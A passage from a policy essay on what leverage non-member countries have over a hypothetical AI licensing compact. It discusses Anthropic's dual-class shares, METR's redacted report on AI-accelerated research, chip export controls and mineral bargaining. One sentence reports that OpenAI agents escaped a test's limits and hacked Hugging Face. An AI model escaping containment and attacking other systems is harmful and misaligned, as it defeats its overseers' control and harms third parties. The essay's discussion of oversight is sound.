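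No single fund could leave Anthropic short of money soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. He also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Commitments of that size could make Anthropic more dependent on investors and lenders if its revenue grew too slowly. It might then listen to several large funds acting together, but another investor would probably just replace a small country's fund.

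### Shareholders who can't win a vote

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which would let any foreign government's fund buy in. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains why the fund would gain very little control. The public can buy only Class A shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9 percent of the vote. The seven founders own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries the other 50.1 percent on almost every question. Another share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the directors.

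Anthropic warned investors in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If Country B's pension fund demanded safer training and every other public shareholder agreed, the founders could still outvote them.

Under the filing, the founders lose control of their share of the vote in two narrow cases. If most of them can't agree on how to vote it, it is divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Even then, the trust would still choose most of the board. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, a power that no foreign government has.

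A disappointed shareholder can sell, but this hurts the company only if many others sell too. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, so investors have had little financial reason to avoid them.

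Other companies are more open to pressure from shareholders. Norway's state fund owns more than one percent of both Microsoft and Nvidia, where each share carries one vote. The fund can't decide a vote alone, but it can question directors at the annual meeting and publish how it votes. Country B would need a comparable fund and the support of many other investors to change a company's policy in this way.

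### Customers abroad

Customers can punish a company by leaving, but only if they know what it did and can manage without it. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, so foreign customers matter to it. That same month it stopped serving companies that were mostly Chinese-owned, although an Anthropic executive expected this to cost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

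Customers have even less leverage when computing power and chips are scarce. If a bank in Country B cancels its subscription in protest, it loses a useful tool, while the developer can use the freed computing power for another customer. Similarly, a chip manufacturer that can sell everything it makes has little need for Country A's orders.

Governments can exert more pressure than individual customers because they control who may sell in their country. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. Italy had a large market and could enforce European law, and its demands were easy to meet. A small country that demanded changes to a training run would be more likely to lose access to the product.

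A company that is eager to sell to foreign customers may lobby its own government on their behalf. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced chips about 120 countries could buy. Nvidia publicly attacked the rule, and several of the countries concerned, including Poland, complained. The Trump administration dropped it in May, days before most of it was due to take effect. It is hard to tell how much the foreign complaints, Nvidia's lobbying and the change of president each contributed to that decision. Still, it would help Country A to find a manufacturer that is losing money because of the chip ban. A manufacturer would have less reason to help if other buyers were taking its whole supply.

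### Other countries' testers

The compact authority's peers would include the institutes that other governments have set up to test AI models. An institute in a non-member state could publish a poor test result for an AI system, or refuse to accept the authority's assurance that the system is safe, but it would first need access to it.

Britain is a good test of what a well-equipped foreign government can do about American companies. In a written parliamentary exchange, *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), an MP asked whether Britain had discussed with the United States Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore replied that the UK's AI Security Institute tests the world's most capable models before their release and that the two governments talk regularly about AI, but he did not say whether they had discussed the pause.

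In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In a letter to the minister for AI, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the House of Commons science committee asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. If a committee in a country with one of the leading institutes has to ask about reporting requirements, Country B can't assume that anyone would tell it about an accident.

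Country B could test any model on public sale, and might find that it helps with cyberattacks. It could not test a system still in training or one that a developer uses only internally, so it could misjudge how fast that developer is progressing. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that its rate of progress has hardly changed apart from one jump, but that this argument fails once the internal models are included.

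### What METR could tell a foreign government

METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Country B has good reason to care, because faster progress leaves other governments less time to prepare for a dangerous system.

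Anthropic gave the evaluators measurements of its model training, including the computing power it used, along with scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. They judged that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

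The company had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions covered the analysis of what might slow progress down.

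Country B can learn the conclusion, how uncertain the evaluators are, and what kinds of evidence exist, so it can ask for that evidence by name. It can't check the reasoning or work out for itself whether progress is likely to slow next year. Even the full data wouldn't settle everything, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

Outside review is still valuable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the August risk report with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet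 doubled the speed of research. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two overall. An official in Country B who read only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

On 27 November the chair of the Commons business committee, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title that day, argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify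 withholding it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne's argument is good and Country B could use it too, but from a weaker position, because Anthropic values its work with the British government and may want nothing from Country B. The company might also fear that a foreign government would pass its methods to a local developer. The United States Congress can go further than Britain or Country B. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would legally oblige the company to hand over documents. A legislature with that power is an insider, so Country B would need American politicians to ask its questions.

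### Reputation without an agreed standard

Anyone can criticise the compact without permission. The sanction is a loss of goodwill at home and abroad, but it works only if the audience accepts the critic's standard and believes the critic's facts.

Governments share few standards on AI. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) cites a 2024 United Nations count of which states belonged to the seven most important international AI initiatives outside the UN. Only the G7 members belonged to all seven, and a hundred states belonged to none. He thinks the main thing missing is a set of red lines, above all against AI that people could not control or contain. Without agreed red lines, a member of the regime could answer Country B's criticism by saying that it had broken no rule.

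Country A has slightly more to cite. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one led by the United States and the other by China. Both called for helping developing countries, and the Chinese-led one encouraged a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. Neither is binding, and neither mentions a right to buy chips. But governments that supported them would have some difficulty explaining a blanket ban on sales to poor countries.

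Country B's best standard for judging the members would probably be the compact's own licensing rules. If the members had promised to assess every large training run and then skipped an assessment, Country B could accuse them of breaking their word. Someone would first have to discover the failure, however. Journalists catch some failures. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites an OECD database in which recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The database draws on news reports, so part of the increase may reflect growing press interest, and it misses accidents that companies keep quiet.

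Independent experts could supply better facts, but there are few of them and the companies want to hire them. In the same September letter, the Commons science committee called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford had taken a senior role at Anthropic while still chairing a British public research agency.

Country C, by contrast, knows its own conduct better than anyone but has an obvious reason to deny the charge. It could invite a respected foreign institute to inspect its data centres and publish the result. If it refused all inspection, the audience would probably believe the list.

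### What outsiders could withhold

Bargaining power constrains members through negotiation, so a state outside the regime can use it without an agreed standard if it has something the members want. Chesterman observes that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and strategic inputs, while a few private companies decide what to build and when to release it. A country may therefore be able to interrupt a developer's supplies without gaining any say in the developer's safeguards.

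Control over minerals has produced the clearest result so far. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. In October 2025 it announced broad new controls on exporting them. Within weeks it suspended those controls in exchange for the United States suspending its extension of the Entity List. China obtained that suspension without having a seat in the American agency that wrote the extension.

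Few countries have anything comparable. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines more than two-thirds of the world's cobalt, and after it suspended exports in February 2025, the price more than doubled over the year. But most cobalt goes into batteries, so a ban would affect car makers more than AI companies. Buyers also adapt to shortages. Ukraine made about half of the purified neon that chip factories used until Russia's invasion stopped production in 2022. Prices rose steeply, but the factories kept running by using their stocks and found other suppliers.

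A country with cheap electricity and empty land can offer sites for data centres. The United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States in May 2025 to host one of the largest AI campuses in the world, and promised to invest in American data centres. That November, the American government allowed an Emirati company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Country A might make a similar offer and ask for a share of the computing power for its hospitals and universities.

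The economist Raymond Vernon observed that a foreign company loses leverage once it has built a mine, because it can't take the mine home. Once a data centre is built, the host government could likewise threaten to tax it or cut its power. But chips age much faster than mines, so Country A would be left with an increasingly outdated data centre if the five governments refused to send replacements.

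Skilled people are harder to use as leverage. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites an estimate that 42 percent of top-tier AI talent moves abroad. The countries that trained these researchers have helped build the leading companies, but they can't decently stop people from leaving and have little power to call them back. A government could attract some home with good jobs and computing power, which Country A is short of.

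The ability to build a rival system is probably an outsider's strongest source of leverage, because the compact can't control frontier AI if others develop it outside the rules. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an encouraging precedent. It restricted trade with non-members in chemicals that damage the ozone layer. China and India, which could make those chemicals themselves, stayed out. In 1990 the members created a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes, starting at $160 million and rising by $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. The members got wider controls, and countries with much less bargaining power could also use the fund.

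Country C can bargain with the cooperation the authority wants from it. It could offer to admit inspectors in return for removal from the list, but it would lose this leverage if it admitted them unconditionally.

### A strong outsider and a small one

If Country A is a large economy that refines a scarce metal, has its own AI developers and buys a great deal of foreign software, the five might offer it chips in exchange for inspections, or invite it to join. It could also turn to a rival organisation, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization that China has proposed.

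The other state is an island of half a million people with one university. It has no metals, and foreign companies would hardly notice if it stopped buying from them. Okolo and Raji report that only 27 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet, and that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. They also cite a forecast that training a leading model will cost a billion dollars by 2027. The island can't credibly threaten to build such a model either, so it can only criticise the regime or join with other states.

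Grant and Keohane argue that, in world politics generally, penalties that states impose on one another can work among relative equals, but small and poor countries lack the capacity to hold the powerful to account in any systematic way. Regional groups could help. The African Union, which adopted a common AI strategy in 2024, could negotiate for data centres or test models on behalf of all 55 members. However, the strategy isn't binding, and a company could still offer one member a better deal for abandoning the common position.

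A strong outsider may succeed without helping the island. China's bargain over rare earths, for example, mainly relieved Chinese companies. If the large version of Country A became the compact's sixth member, the island would lose its most useful ally.

### Proposals for a regime that answers to non-members

The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, wants a global framework for AI safety centred on the United Nations. Its work on this, led by researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, criticises export controls for reducing the room for cooperation. That position suits China, but Country A would share it. Countries A, B and C would all be insiders in a UN framework, but it would be hard to establish. Chesterman recalls that governments discussing AI at a UN summit in 2024 had "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

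Okolo and Raji focus on what outsiders lack at home. They call for redistributing resources, for meaningful participation in rule-making, and for building research and policy skills in poorer countries. This would take years and wouldn't oblige the compact to listen. But Country B would then have people who could read a technical assessment and notice what was missing.

Britain is trying to supply a standard. Elmore told Parliament that the prime minister had called for international agreement on four guardrails, and that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. The G20 includes India, Brazil and the African Union, so an agreement there would have much wider support than one among five governments. Chesterman's minimum includes a rule that people can always trace an AI system's actions to a person, company or state. This would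 help Country B identify whom to blame after an accident.

### Could outside pressure make everyone less safe?

Defenders of the compact could object that its controls protect outsiders too, and that every concession weakens those controls. If Country A uses its bargaining power to get a large shipment of chips, inspectors have one more place to watch. If several strong states do the same, the licensing rules may cover only a fraction of the world's computing power. Country B, which gains nothing from the chips, would face a greater risk of an accident.

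Publicity can also do harm. Grant and Keohane expected heavy criticism of the World Bank's dams to make it reluctant to build more, even good ones. An authority that foreign governments attacked over every refusal might start approving doubtful orders to avoid further attacks. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence could also be correct. If publication helped other developers speed up, Country B would be better informed but in more danger.

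This is a serious objection to using leverage to get chips without conditions, but a much weaker one to Country B's demands for precautions and information. Some developers might even welcome those demands. Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to "pace the frontier", and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that Anthropic won't do this unless the whole industry does. A company in that position has a reason to want foreign governments to press its competitors.

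Ignoring outsiders is risky, at least when they are strong. A country that can't buy chips on any terms may build its own or turn to a rival supplier, and the authority would then have no inspectors there. The authority could extend its controls by offering chips in return for inspections, as the ozone treaty offered money in return for membership. The five have less to fear from refusing the island, so its safety and its access to AI would depend heavily on what others decided.

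### The options for each country

In this table, "available" means that a country could apply the pressure now, even if doing so achieved little. "Conditional" means that the country would first need something it may not have.

| Mechanism | Country A, refused chips | Country B, exposed to risk | Country C, listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical and supervisory | Closed: only members supervise the agencies that refuse its orders | Closed: only members can question the officials who license training | Closed: only members can discipline those who compile the list |
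| Fiscal | Conditional: it needs a fund whose money AI companies want | Conditional: it needs a fund willing to put safety before growth | Closed: members pay for the authority, and companies may refuse its money |
| Legal | Conditional: it needs a broken trade promise and a working tribunal | Conditional: it needs a member that accepts a court's jurisdiction | Conditional: it needs a treaty promise that the listing breaks |
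| Market | Conditional: sellers must want its orders enough to lobby for it | Conditional: its market must be too large for developers to abandon | Closed: suppliers and banks are likely to act on the list against it |
| Peer | Closed: testing a model doesn't show whether refusing chips was justified | Conditional: its testers need access to unreleased systems | Conditional: a respected institute must inspect it and dispute the finding |
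| Public reputational | Available: it can quote UN resolutions, though they promise no chips | Available: it can quote METR and the compact's own rules | Available: it can publish a reply, but needs outside evidence to be believed |
| Negotiation constraint (not accountability) | Conditional: it needs a scarce input, a good site or a rival supplier | Conditional: it needs something to trade for precautions | Available: it can offer the cooperation that the authority wants |
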